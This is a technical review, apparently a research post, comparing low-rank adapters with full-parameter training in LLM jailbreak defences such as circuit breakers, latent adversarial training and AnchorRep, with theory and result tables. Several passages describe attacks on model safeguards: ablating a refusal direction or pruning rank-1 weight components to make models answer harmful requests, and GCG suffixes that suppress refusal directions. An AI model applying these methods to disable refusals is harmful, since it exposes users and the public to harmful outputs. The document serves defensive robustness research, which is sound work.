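RR adapts 21 layers with seven matrices each, or 147 matrices in a Llama-type model. If one adapter has no effect on an input, the others can still act on it. If the network were a chain of 147 linear layers, the total change to its output would be a sum of 147 terms, one for each adapter, each of rank at most $r$. The requirement would then weaken from $r \geq k$ to $147r \geq k$. Rank-1 adapters could cover up to 147 directions. From rank 28 upwards, $147r$ would exceed the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so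 this argument would give no limit.

These figures are upper limits, since several adapters may well learn the same direction. They also depend on where the attack or the loss acts. Only 77 of RR's adapted matrices come at or before layer 10, the first layer where it reroutes activations. A LAT perturbation added at layer 30 of 32 passes through only the last two or three layers, which have at most 21 matrices, so rank-16 adapters there could respond to at most 336 directions. If low rank does limit robustness, attacks on late layers are a good place to look for the effect.

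Real layers are also nonlinear, which weakens the argument further. A harmful input may avoid the directions that the first adapter acts on, but attention and the MLP then mix its components, and a later adapter may act on the result. A small change can also have large effects downstream. In the MLP, for example, the gate's output multiplies the up projection's output, so adapting one direction in the gate can suppress many different signals.

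Full-parameter training also misses some input directions, because its data are finite. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms, each of which acts only along the direction of one training input. Under plain gradient descent, a full update therefore has no effect on directions that never occur in the training inputs. This is only approximately true for Adam, which rescales each entry separately. Neither a full update nor an adapter would stop an attack along such a direction. Full rank helps only on directions that training covers but a low-rank update lacks the rank to include.

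Finally, the original model already refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, so the defence has to change its behaviour only where those refusals fail. The relevant $k$ is therefore smaller than the number of dimensions needed to describe all harmful text. A rank limit is still possible, but for these reasons the single-layer bound cannot predict the rank at which it would appear.

### Fitting a new task without losing the old one

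*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) addresses the second question about rank, whether adapters preserve more of a model's usefulness. It models safety training as linear regression. A "base task" represents the ability to be preserved, such as reasoning, and a "fine-tuning task" represents safety. Each task has a target matrix $\Theta$ that gives the correct outputs. Each task's inputs consist of a random signal inside that task's own subspace and random noise outside it, and the correct output depends only on the signal. Training starts from $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which solves the base task perfectly.

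The theorems use the stable rank of a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. Stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. A matrix with eight equal singular values has a stable rank of 8, while one dominated by a single large value has a stable rank near 1, even if it also has many small ones.

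Xue and Mirzasoleiman make these assumptions:

- The signal subspaces of the two tasks are perpendicular.
- Each task has some noise, but much less than the other task has signal.
- For the third result below, the largest singular value of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, divided by the smallest nonzero one of $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$, is below the fine-tuning task's signal-to-noise ratio.

Let $L_{\text{ft}}$ and $L_{\text{base}}$ be the average squared errors on the two tasks, and let $C$ be the error of a model that always outputs zero. The first result is that full-parameter training, run until it converges, learns the new task and loses the old one:

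$$L_{\text{ft}}=0,\qquad L_{\text{base}}\geq C$$

Inputs from the fine-tuning task contain a little noise in the base task's subspace, where the correct fine-tuning output is zero. The best weights for the fine-tuning task therefore output zero in that subspace, which erases $\Theta_{\text{base}}$.

The second result is a lower bound for an adapter of rank $r$:

$$L_{\text{ft}}\;\geq\; C\left(1-\frac{r}{\text{stable rank of }\Theta_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

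If safety has a stable rank of 8, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least $1-1/8$, or seven eighths, of the loss. For an adapter of rank 8 or more, the bound is zero or negative, so it gives no information.

The third result covers adapters with rank to spare. Let $r_{\text{ft}}$ be the exact rank of $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$ and let $\Delta = r - r_{\text{ft}}$ be the overshoot. If $\Delta\geq 0$, the fine-tuning loss is negligible and

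$$L_{\text{base}}\;\leq\; C\,\frac{\Delta}{\text{stable rank of }\Theta_{\text{base}}}+\text{a negligible term}$$

Once the adapter has learned the new task, it can reduce the fine-tuning loss further only by suppressing the response to noise, so the spare ranks erase the largest components of the base map one by one. If the base map spreads its strength over many directions, erasing one component does little damage. In one of the paper's simulations, the base map has a stable rank of 118.5, so 8 spare ranks reduce $C$ by at most $8/118.5$, or about 7%. With a stable rank of 15.5, the bound rises to 52%. With a stable rank of 1.2, no adapter rank did well on both tasks in the simulations.

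This account explains how a low rank could protect a model's abilities, and it fits the claim by Zou and colleagues that adapters improved retention in RR. But the result for full-parameter training depends on training to convergence. The paper's formula for gradient descent shows that the speed of learning along a direction depends on the square of the input's scale in that direction. If the signal has ten times the scale of the noise, the model learns the new task about a hundred times faster than it forgets the base task. Stopping after it has learned the new task but before it forgets the base task would preserve most of the base task without an adapter.

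The two adapter results also leave a gap, because the lower bound uses the stable rank of the safety map while the upper bound requires $r$ to reach the map's exact rank. A map can have a stable rank of 1.2 and an exact rank in the hundreds, and the bounds provide little information about adapters with ranks between those values.

The model's main limitation for adversarial training is that it has no adversary. Both losses are averages over random inputs, and the paper treats jailbreak benchmarks as out of scope. Suppose the safety map has eight equal singular values and the adapter has rank 7. The average fine-tuning loss is then about one eighth of $C$, which looks like a near success. But an attacker could choose inputs along the one missing direction, where the error is as large as it was before training. The average loss falls gradually with each added rank, but the worst-case error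 in this example stays the same until the adapter reaches rank 8.

### How many directions refusal uses

Whether a low-rank update is enough depends largely on how many dimensions safety behavior occupies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known evidence that this number is very low, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average residual-stream activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and picked the layer and token position where this difference worked best. Removing this direction from the activations at every layer made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request for the health benefits of yoga.

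Removing the direction $\hat{r}$ (a vector of length 1) is equivalent to editing each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}}-\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W_{\text{out}}$$

The change to each matrix has rank 1, so rank-1 adapters on those matrices could represent it. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 79.2% for the changed Qwen 7B. For the changed Llama 2 7B, it was 79.9% without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so even in this case one direction did not control every refusal.

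Disabling refusal is a different task from making it robust, however, because an attacker needs to break only one necessary step, which a defender has to make work on every harmful input. Adding the refusal direction everywhere is also a very small change, but it makes the model refuse everything. The hard part is refusing disguised harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, and Arditi and colleagues did not measure how many dimensions that takes.

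Research on weights gives a higher estimate of the rank involved in refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) split the weight matrices of Llama 2 chat models into rank-1 components. About 2.5% of these components mattered for refusals but were perpendicular to those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing them raised attack success from zero to over 90% while mostly preserving usefulness. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 2.5% is about 100 components, well above the rank of 16 common in adapters. However, this is the number removed to break safety with little loss of usefulness, and an adapter that builds on existing refusals may need a much lower rank.

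Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the single-direction account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported larger cones.

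Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the original difference-of-averages direction. They also optimised GCG suffixes to suppress one of these independent directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Attackers who can only type text can therefore reach directions other than the main one, so a defence that strengthens only the main direction could leave the model vulnerable.

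Much of the variety in refusals seems to be in their style. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, unanswerable and incomplete requests. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the main difference was the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals intact for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for safety refusals, which are the ones that matter for jailbreaks, were more alike.

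Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise the strongest doubts about a separate safety subspace in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions of the weight change that alignment had produced in five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the aligned models further on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new update along the alignment directions preserved more of the gain in mathematical ability or harmfulness than keeping a random part of equal size. When the training data mixed mathematics with 20% harmful examples, removing the alignment directions reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so the removal did not selectively target the harm.

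These experiments test whether safety is separable from other abilities, but they don't measure how many dimensions it has. A safety update could have rank 1 and still lie along a direction that the model also uses for mathematics. The regression theorems assume that the two tasks occupy perpendicular subspaces, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions. If the overlap is large, even an adapter of the right rank could damage ordinary abilities.

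### Training can change the dimension

The dimension of refusal also depends on how developers train it. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and subtracted its average activation on harmless prompts from its activation on each harmful prompt. The matrix of these differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Labunets traced this low rank partly to repetitive training data. If every refusal begins with the same token, the gradients from that token point in nearly the same direction.

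To test this, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. He compared the models once each refused about 60% of the time. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then disabled fewer refusals. This suggests that some defences, such as R2D2, which trains towards one fixed refusal, make refusal low-dimensional by design. An adapter may match a full update on such an objective but fall short on one that deliberately spreads refusal over many directions.

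Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the spread differently. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B chat: the original, one trained against embedding attacks, and one trained with an earlier form of LAT that perturbs only layer 4. They took the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then measured how much of the variance in these differences each singular component explained.

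| Model | First component | Second component | Implied stable rank | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 2.0 | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 44% | 5% | 2.3 | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 1.8 | 16.9% |

The implied stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance. Latent adversarial training (LAT) quadrupled the second component's share, so refusal used two strong directions instead of one. But it also strengthened the first component, and together the two explained about 74% of the variance, up from 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to disperse refusal, but concluded that LAT concentrates it. The LAT model was also no more robust than the original to the removal of its own refusal direction, while training on embedding attacks improved this robustness considerably.

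All three stable ranks are far below 16, but they describe activations rather than weights, so they are only indirect evidence that small adapters have enough rank. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained rank-8 adapters to make Llama 3.2 3B less harmless or less helpful. He compared the main directions of the weight changes with the activation directions that best distinguished the two objectives, and the highest cosine similarity was about 0.098. This low similarity is partly expected, because he adapted only the query and value projections, which do not write directly to the residual stream.

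Paul also built adapters directly from activation differences, without gradient descent, and every one of them left the model unable to write coherent text. Arditi and colleagues did convert their refusal direction into a working weight edit, so this is sometimes possible. But a behaviour that occupies two dimensions in the activations may need a change of rank higher than 2 in some weight matrices.

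### The capacity argument from image models

The main reason to expect a rank limit to cap robustness is that image classifiers seem to need larger networks to become robust. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network under adversarial training gained robustness only by losing accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that adversarially trained models became more robust as they grew, with some exceptions under attacks that refine a perturbation over several steps. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that robustness kept improving as networks deepened, up to 638 layers, although extra depth barely improves the accuracy of already deep networks on ordinary images.

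*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) considers networks flexible enough to fit any labels on $n$ examples. It measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Fitting only the examples is possible with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$, but also keeping the label constant in a region around each example requires a much larger one.

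The evidence that limited capacity caps robustness is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted simple gradient attacks better because their gradients were smaller, but they were not robust to a stronger, optimisation-based attack. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that small networks often have robust weight settings, but that training at a constant attack strength fails to find them. Raising the strength gradually helps. Some apparent capacity limits are therefore training difficulties, and low-rank adapters could have the same difficulties even when they can represent a robust solution.

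The argument transfers poorly to adapters, partly because they start from a model that can already refuse. Another reason is that the image experiments varied the size of the whole network, whereas an adapter's rank does not change the size of the final model. After merging, Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights whether training used rank 1 or a full update.

The adapters also do not seem to be short of trainable parameters. At rank 16, RR's adapters would have more than 10,000 parameters for each of the 2,400 examples in its training run. Adversarial training is more demanding than this ratio suggests, because the attack generates new perturbations at each step, but the model has to learn only one broad distinction, between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

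The closest test in language models, *Decomposed Trust* (2025), found the opposite effect. It examined models compressed by replacing their weight matrices with low-rank versions, which reduces the capacity of the whole network. Under adversarial attack, the compressed models lost less accuracy than the originals. The paper attributes this to the removal of small singular values, which makes the layers less sensitive to small changes in their input. But the experiments involved neither adapters nor adversarial training, and accuracy under attack differs from resistance to jailbreaks.

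If a capacity limit did carry over, it might appear as it did in the small networks of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training could still make a low-rank model robust, but it would worsen the model's ordinary behaviour, so the model would refuse more harmless requests than a fully updated one at the same attack success rate.

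## Experiments comparing low-rank with full updates under adversarial training

A direct test of rank would train two copies of a model against the same attacks, one through a low-rank update and one by updating all its weights. The closest published experiment is in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained both kinds of model against latent attacks. However, its models classify text instead of answering requests, and its low-rank update is not LoRA.

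### A low-rank edit at one layer

He and colleagues used three binary classification tasks: judging whether an IMDB film review is positive, detecting spam in the EnronSpam emails, and PasswordMatch, an artificial task about passwords. They added a two-class output layer to Pythia 1.4B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned each whole model on clean examples, and then applied the defences. The attacker appends ten tokens to a text and succeeds if a correct classification becomes wrong.

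The low-rank defence uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes all the weights and edits the hidden state $h$ at a single layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ has $r$ perpendicular rows of length 1, so $Rh$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along those $r$ directions. The trained map $Wh+b$ computes new coordinates, and $R^{\top}$ adds the difference between new and old back to $h$, leaving the rest of $h$ unchanged. He and colleagues used rank 64, which gives the edit about 524,000 trainable parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, as many as a rank-64 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. RR's adapters cover 147 matrices.

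This defence is therefore close to the single-layer case, where linear algebra predicts a rank limit. The edit cannot correct any part of an attack that lies outside its 64 directions, and the later layers cannot learn to compensate because they are frozen.

### Results against full-parameter training

The study has two full-parameter arms. LAT applies perturbations at one layer to the last 20 tokens. The other arm is a version of R2D2 that runs for four to seven rounds, depending on the model. Each round runs GCG on 200 examples, adds the new adversarial texts to a growing pool, and trains the model for 200 gradient steps on a mix of 80% attacked and 20% clean examples. A third arm, CAT, trains rank-16 LoRA adapters on a model compressed to 4 bits.

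These results are on IMDB, with GCG and RandomToken as the two test attacks. RandomToken replaces all ten added tokens at random, up to 500 times.

| Model | Defence | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy | GCG success | RandomToken success | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 98% | 97% | 93% | – |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 8% | 3,750 |
| | LAT | 100% | 95% | 2% | 0% | 167 |
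| | CAT, LoRA | 0.56% | 98% | 8% | 1% | 185 |
| | LAT, ReFT | 0.007% | 98% | 15% | 5% | 140 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | – | 100% | 99% | 98% | – |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 96% | 35% | 7% | 331 |
| | LAT | 100% | 95% | 10% | 6% | 66 |
| | CAT, LoRA | 0.96% | 97% | 35% | 3% | 76 |
| | LAT, ReFT | 0.009% | 98% | 26% | 38% | 39 |
| Pythia 1.4B | None | – | 97% | 97% | 73% | – |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 100% | 19% | 5% | 162 |
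| | LAT | 100% | 96% | 14% | 1% | 29 |
| | CAT, LoRA | 0.95% | 98% | 19% | 4% | 32 |
| | LAT, ReFT | 0.02% | 94% | 33% | 14% | 20 |

Full-parameter LAT resisted GCG better than the low-rank version on all three models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. Each rate comes from about 100 attacked examples, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The low-rank version did particularly badly against RandomToken on Qwen, which He and colleagues attribute to random suffixes exploiting a bias towards positive classifications that GCG did not fully expose.

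CAT's adapters came much closer to full-parameter LAT on Llama and Pythia than on Qwen. The gaps were six points on Llama and five on Pythia, which could be chance, but 25 on Qwen. CAT attacks the embeddings and LAT attacks a middle layer, so the difference in attack could explain these gaps as easily as the adapters could. R2D2 shows how much the attack matters. It trained every weight of Llama on the same kind of attack as the test, and GCG still succeeded 58% of the time. He et al. note that more rounds might improve R2D2.

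Low-rank LAT used 29.6% less computation per step than full LAT on average, but part of that saving came from attacks that needed less computation. CAT needed more computation than full LAT because its inner attack takes ten steps through the whole model. It also saved little memory, because adapters throughout the network still require the processor to store activations for most layers. In separate measurements on Qwen, memory use peaked at 56.4 GB for full LAT, 51.2 GB for CAT and 14.8 GB for low-rank LAT.

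### Separating rank from the cheaper attacks

The low-rank arm in these results differs from full LAT in both its attacks and its update. To save computation, He and colleagues removed 25% of the MLP neurons from a copy of the model, keeping those with the most influence on the loss, as estimated from activations and gradients. They searched for perturbations on this smaller copy and applied them to the full model during training. Perturbations found this way may be weaker, which would reduce robustness at any rank.

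For two tasks on Pythia, they also trained the low-rank defence with attacks computed on the full model:

| GCG success, Pythia 1.4B | Full LAT | Low-rank, full-model attacks | Low-rank, surrogate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| EnronSpam | 29% | 26% | 8% |

On IMDB, the surrogate accounts for 7 of the 19 points between the low-rank defence and full LAT. The other 12 points are about two standard errors, so that difference is probably real, but not certainly. On EnronSpam, the low-rank defence appears far better than full LAT when it trains on surrogate attacks, but the two are practically equal with full-model attacks. He et al. suggest that pruning may have removed noisy neurons and given the attack a cleaner search direction.

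On PasswordMatch, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against full LAT, 52% against the low-rank defence with surrogate attacks and 4% against R2D2. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens change them a lot. Training with latent perturbations seems to prepare a model poorly for that, even when it updates all the weights.

Even the runs with full-model attacks do not isolate the effect of rank, because the attack settings also differed between arms. In the Pythia runs on IMDB, both arms attacked layer 4, but the limit on perturbation size was 0.5 for full LAT and 0.2 for low-rank LAT. The limits were 1.0 and 0.5 on Llama, and 1.5 and 0.5 on Qwen, where the attacks also acted at different layers (8 for full LAT and 18 for low-rank LAT). The two arms also computed their attack steps differently, so the limits may not be directly comparable. If full LAT did train against stronger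 attacks, some of its advantage comes from them.

ReFT also restricts where the model can change. A weight update, whether full or LoRA, affects every token that passes through the layer, while this defence edits only a window at the end of the text. When He and colleagues shortened the window from 20 tokens to one, GCG's success rate on Pythia rose from 26% to 61%. They proved why editing only the last token $T$ can fail. Let $o$ be the next attention layer's output at that token without an attack, and $\hat{o}$ its output with the attack and the edit. Then

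$$\lVert \hat{o}-o\rVert \;\geq\; \Big\lVert \sum_{t<T} a_t W_V\Delta_t\Big\rVert - E$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the perturbation left at an earlier token $t$, $a_t$ is the attention that token $T$ pays to it, $W_V$ is the value projection, and $E$ collects the error left at token $T$ and the changes in attention. If the sum is larger than $E$, the attack reaches the last token however well the edit repairs that token's own state. Raising the rank would not fix this.

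The layer mattered too, as an edit near the end of the network worked much worse than one in the early or middle layers. Some of the difference between low-rank and full LAT may therefore come from confining the edit to one layer and 20 tokens.

### Robustness at different ranks

He and colleagues also varied the rank of the edit while keeping their other settings fixed, which makes for a cleaner test than comparing it with full LAT. These are the results for Llama on IMDB:

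| Rank of the edit | Clean accuracy | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 94% |
| 16 | 97% | 87% |
| 32 | 98% | 56% |
| 64 | 98% | 15% |

At rank 4, the defence barely reduced GCG's success rate, which was 97% against the undefended model. Most of the improvement came above rank 16. Clean accuracy barely changed, so an experimenter who measured only that would have concluded that rank 4 was enough. The single-layer argument predicts this pattern.

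The sweep is good evidence that rank can limit robustness when training edits only one layer, but much weaker evidence about LoRA as defences normally use it. On the same model and task, GCG's success rate was 8% against CAT's rank-16 adapters and 87% against the rank-16 single-layer edit. CAT's share of trained parameters matches adapters on all seven projections in all 32 layers, or 224 matrices, so it had many more places to correct an attack. The two defences trained on different attacks, but a gap this large suggests that a rank too low for one layer can be enough when adapters cover the whole network.

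The sweep has other limits. He et al. report one result per rank, and training settings that suit rank 64 may work poorly for rank 4. They did not test ranks above 64, and a higher rank might have closed the remaining gap to full LAT. The version of GCG they use for testing makes only ten token swaps, and a longer attack could raise the 15% figure.

A rank-4 adapter can do well against a fixed set of jailbreaks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with rank-4 adapters on the attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, in the layers before layer 19. Training pushed the model's internal features on successful jailbreak prompts towards its features on unsuccessful ones. Compliance fell from 46% of prompts to 7%. The training and test prompts were random splits of one collection. GCG, by contrast, searches for inputs that defeat the particular model under test. The low rank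 may have been enough because the adapters covered many layers, because the test was easier than a GCG attack, or both.

### Adapters in the unlearning experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues changed the kind of update in an experiment on unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. They trained Llama 2 7B chat to forget the Harry Potter books by rewarding it for predicting a generic rewriting of the text and penalising it for predicting the original. In the LAT version, an attacker perturbed the activations to make the model predict the original text. GPT-4 scored how much the model's completions revealed about the books, from 0 to 1. Some prompts were in Spanish, used a jailbreak, or contained a summary or an extract.

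In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with rank-64 adapters on all linear modules and with rescaled perturbations. Lower familiarity scores mean better unlearning:

| Training | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Main runs, no latent attack | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main runs, LAT | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
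| Adapter runs, no latent attack | 43.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Adapter runs, LAT with rescaling | 44.0% | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the adapter runs gave weaker unlearning with less of a trade-off in general capabilities. The unlearning was clearly weaker, as the LAT model's familiarity score with a summary in the prompt was 0.119, compared with 0.039 in the main runs. The trade-off is smaller only when each LAT run is compared with its matching run without latent attacks. Adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points in the main runs and raised it by 0.8 points in the adapter runs. But the two LAT models ended with almost the same MMLU score, so the adapter model unlearned less without keeping more of its general ability.

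Either the use of adapters or the rescaling of the perturbations could explain the weaker unlearning. The rescaling let the attacker move activations further along directions that vary more between the original and rewritten texts. If this made the attack less effective, training against it would teach the model less, whichever weights it updated. The adapters' rank may also have been too low to remove the knowledge. Separating the two explanations would take two more runs, one with adapters and ordinary perturbations and one with the original kind of update and rescaled perturbations.

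The runs without latent attacks avoid this problem because they have no perturbation to rescale. In those runs, the adapter model scored 2.4 points lower on MMLU and revealed more about the books in three of the four tests. This is weak evidence against the idea that adapters protect general ability. Other training settings may have differed between the two sets of runs, and the paper only implies that the main runs trained the full weights, by presenting the adapters as an addition.

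In the same paper, Sheshadri and colleagues also used both kinds of update to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B. They trained rank-64 adapters for gradient ascent, which directly penalises predicting the hazardous text, and full-rank MLP weights in a few layers for RMU. Adding latent attacks helped in both cases, lowering accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 37.4% to 26.9% with gradient ascent and on a cybersecurity test from 28.4% to 24.4% with RMU. Guessing would score 25%. LAT can therefore work with either kind of update, but the two methods have different losses, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of rank.

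*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* compares eight unlearning methods. Five use full fine-tuning, including RMU with LAT, and three use LoRA, including RR. Each method keeps the kind of update used in its original implementation, so this larger comparison also doesn't test any method with both.

### The missing comparison for jailbreaks

As of December 2026, no published jailbreak study of LAT, CAT or RR appears to compare low-rank and full-parameter updates trained with the same loss and attacks. There is therefore no direct test of either the claim that adapters limit robustness to jailbreaks or the claim that they don't.

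Later work has mostly continued to use adapters, though the settings vary. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplements LAT with rank-64 adapters on six of the seven projections. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses rank 64 on all seven, about 2.1% of the model's parameters, to stop models leaking information. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) trains adapters only in selected layers, such as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 3 8B. For RR, *HARC* (2026) uses rank 16 on all attention and MLP projections.

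Adapter placement varies just as widely for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues put adapters on all linear layers, while *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) puts them on the embedding layer and the query and key projections. The second setup leaves the value and output projections and the MLP unchanged.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) makes matched comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning for classifiers that screen prompts for safety. It tests four set-ups on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. When a text-generating model had a classification layer, LoRA scored 54.5 and full fine-tuning 56.5. When the model wrote a verdict, the scores were 55.7 and 57.7, and when it wrote a verdict and a reason, they were 69.0 and 68.7. The difference was larger for an encoder, a model built to read text instead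 of generating it, which scored 63.8 with LoRA and 69.6 with full fine-tuning. Standard deviations between training runs ranged from 1.5 to 3.7 points, so the differences in the three text-generating set-ups are within ordinary variation. Asking for a reason as well as a verdict raised the score by at least 11 points with either kind of update. The test used a fixed set of prompts rather than an attacker searching for the classifiers' weaknesses.

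## Experiments varying adapter rank and layers in representation-based defences

No published study seems to have trained RR or a similar defence once with adapters and once with full updates, but *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) varied the adapters while keeping the loss the same. It tested adapters in different layers of Llama 3 8B, then repeated one version at a higher rank. At rank 32 the defence worked only with adapters in every layer, but at rank 128 adapters in eight layers were enough.

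### The AnchorRep loss

AnchorRep is a defence against transferred attacks, in which an attacker optimises a jailbreak on one open model and then uses it on another. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a model family, attacks transferred better between models with more similar internal representations, although across families the correlation was weakly negative. They therefore trained the defended model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model called the anchor. For Llama 3 8B, the anchor was Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

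They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take a batch of $N$ prompts and let $X$ be a matrix with one row per prompt, holding the activations at one layer for the prompt's last token. Subtract the average row from every row to get $\tilde{X}$. The matrix $\tilde{K}=\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^{\top}$ then records how similar each pair of prompts is. For the defended model $d$ and the anchor $a$,

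$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_d\tilde{K}_a)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_d^2)\;\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_a^2)}}$$

CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The full loss for Llama 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathrm{CKA}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherency}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

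- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ pulls the activations on harmful prompts towards a refusal direction computed before training.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherency}}$ penalises any change from the original model's activations, with five times as much weight on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts.

The first three terms use activations at layer 16 of 32, and the KL term uses the final output. Training used 30 harmful prompts, 500 harmless passages, 200 safe prompts from XSTest and no jailbreaks.

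Like RR, AnchorRep pushes activations on harmful text away from a reference, protects harmless text, and uses no attacks during training. But RR compares each activation with the same model's original activation, while AnchorRep compares the pattern of activations across several prompts with another model's pattern. Turning every activation by 90 degrees would therefore bring RR's loss to zero but leave the CKA in AnchorRep's loss unchanged, because the prompts would keep the same positions relative to each other. Unlike RR, AnchorRep also gives harmful prompts a target, the refusal direction.

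It is unclear how much of AnchorRep's effect comes from CKA. If a batch contains only two prompts, both models' centred matrices are multiples of the same 2 by 2 matrix, so CKA equals 1 regardless of the weights and gives no gradient. Wertheizer and colleagues used batches of four and report that typically only one or two harmful prompts in each contributed to the CKA term. If so, the term had no effect in many of the Llama training steps. They trained a Mistral 7B version without the CKA term, and none of the transferred attacks worked on it, although its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 32 percentage points higher than the original model's.

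### Adapters in fewer layers

The tests used 2,000 transferred attacks, each a GCG suffix optimised on one of 20 source models. Wertheizer and colleagues report three attack success rates:

- *Self* covers 100 suffixes optimised on the model's own original version.
- *Anchor* covers 100 suffixes optimised on the anchor model.
- *Other* covers 1,800 suffixes from the remaining 18 models.

They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench Hard, a set of 1,320 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and counted how many of the answers were gibberish. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with rank-32 adapters, with the loss at layer 16 throughout:

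| Layers with adapters | ASR: self / anchor / other | Over-refusal | Gibberish | MT-Bench | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5 / 2 / 1% | 66.0% | 0% | 6.42 | – |
| 0–31 (all) | 1 / 0 / 2% | 58.3% | 0.2% | 6.55 | 100% |
| 16–31 (upper half) | 21 / 23 / 12% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 6.49 | 50% |
| 0–15 (lower half) | 31 / 26 / 31% | 13.5% | 16.1% | 6.36 | 50% |
| 12–20 (middle nine) | 31 / 38 / 44% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.58 | 28% |
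| 14–18 (middle five) | 20 / 22 / 12% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 6.53 | 16% |
| 16 only | 18 / 19 / 18% | 30.2% | 1.2% | 6.44 | 3% |

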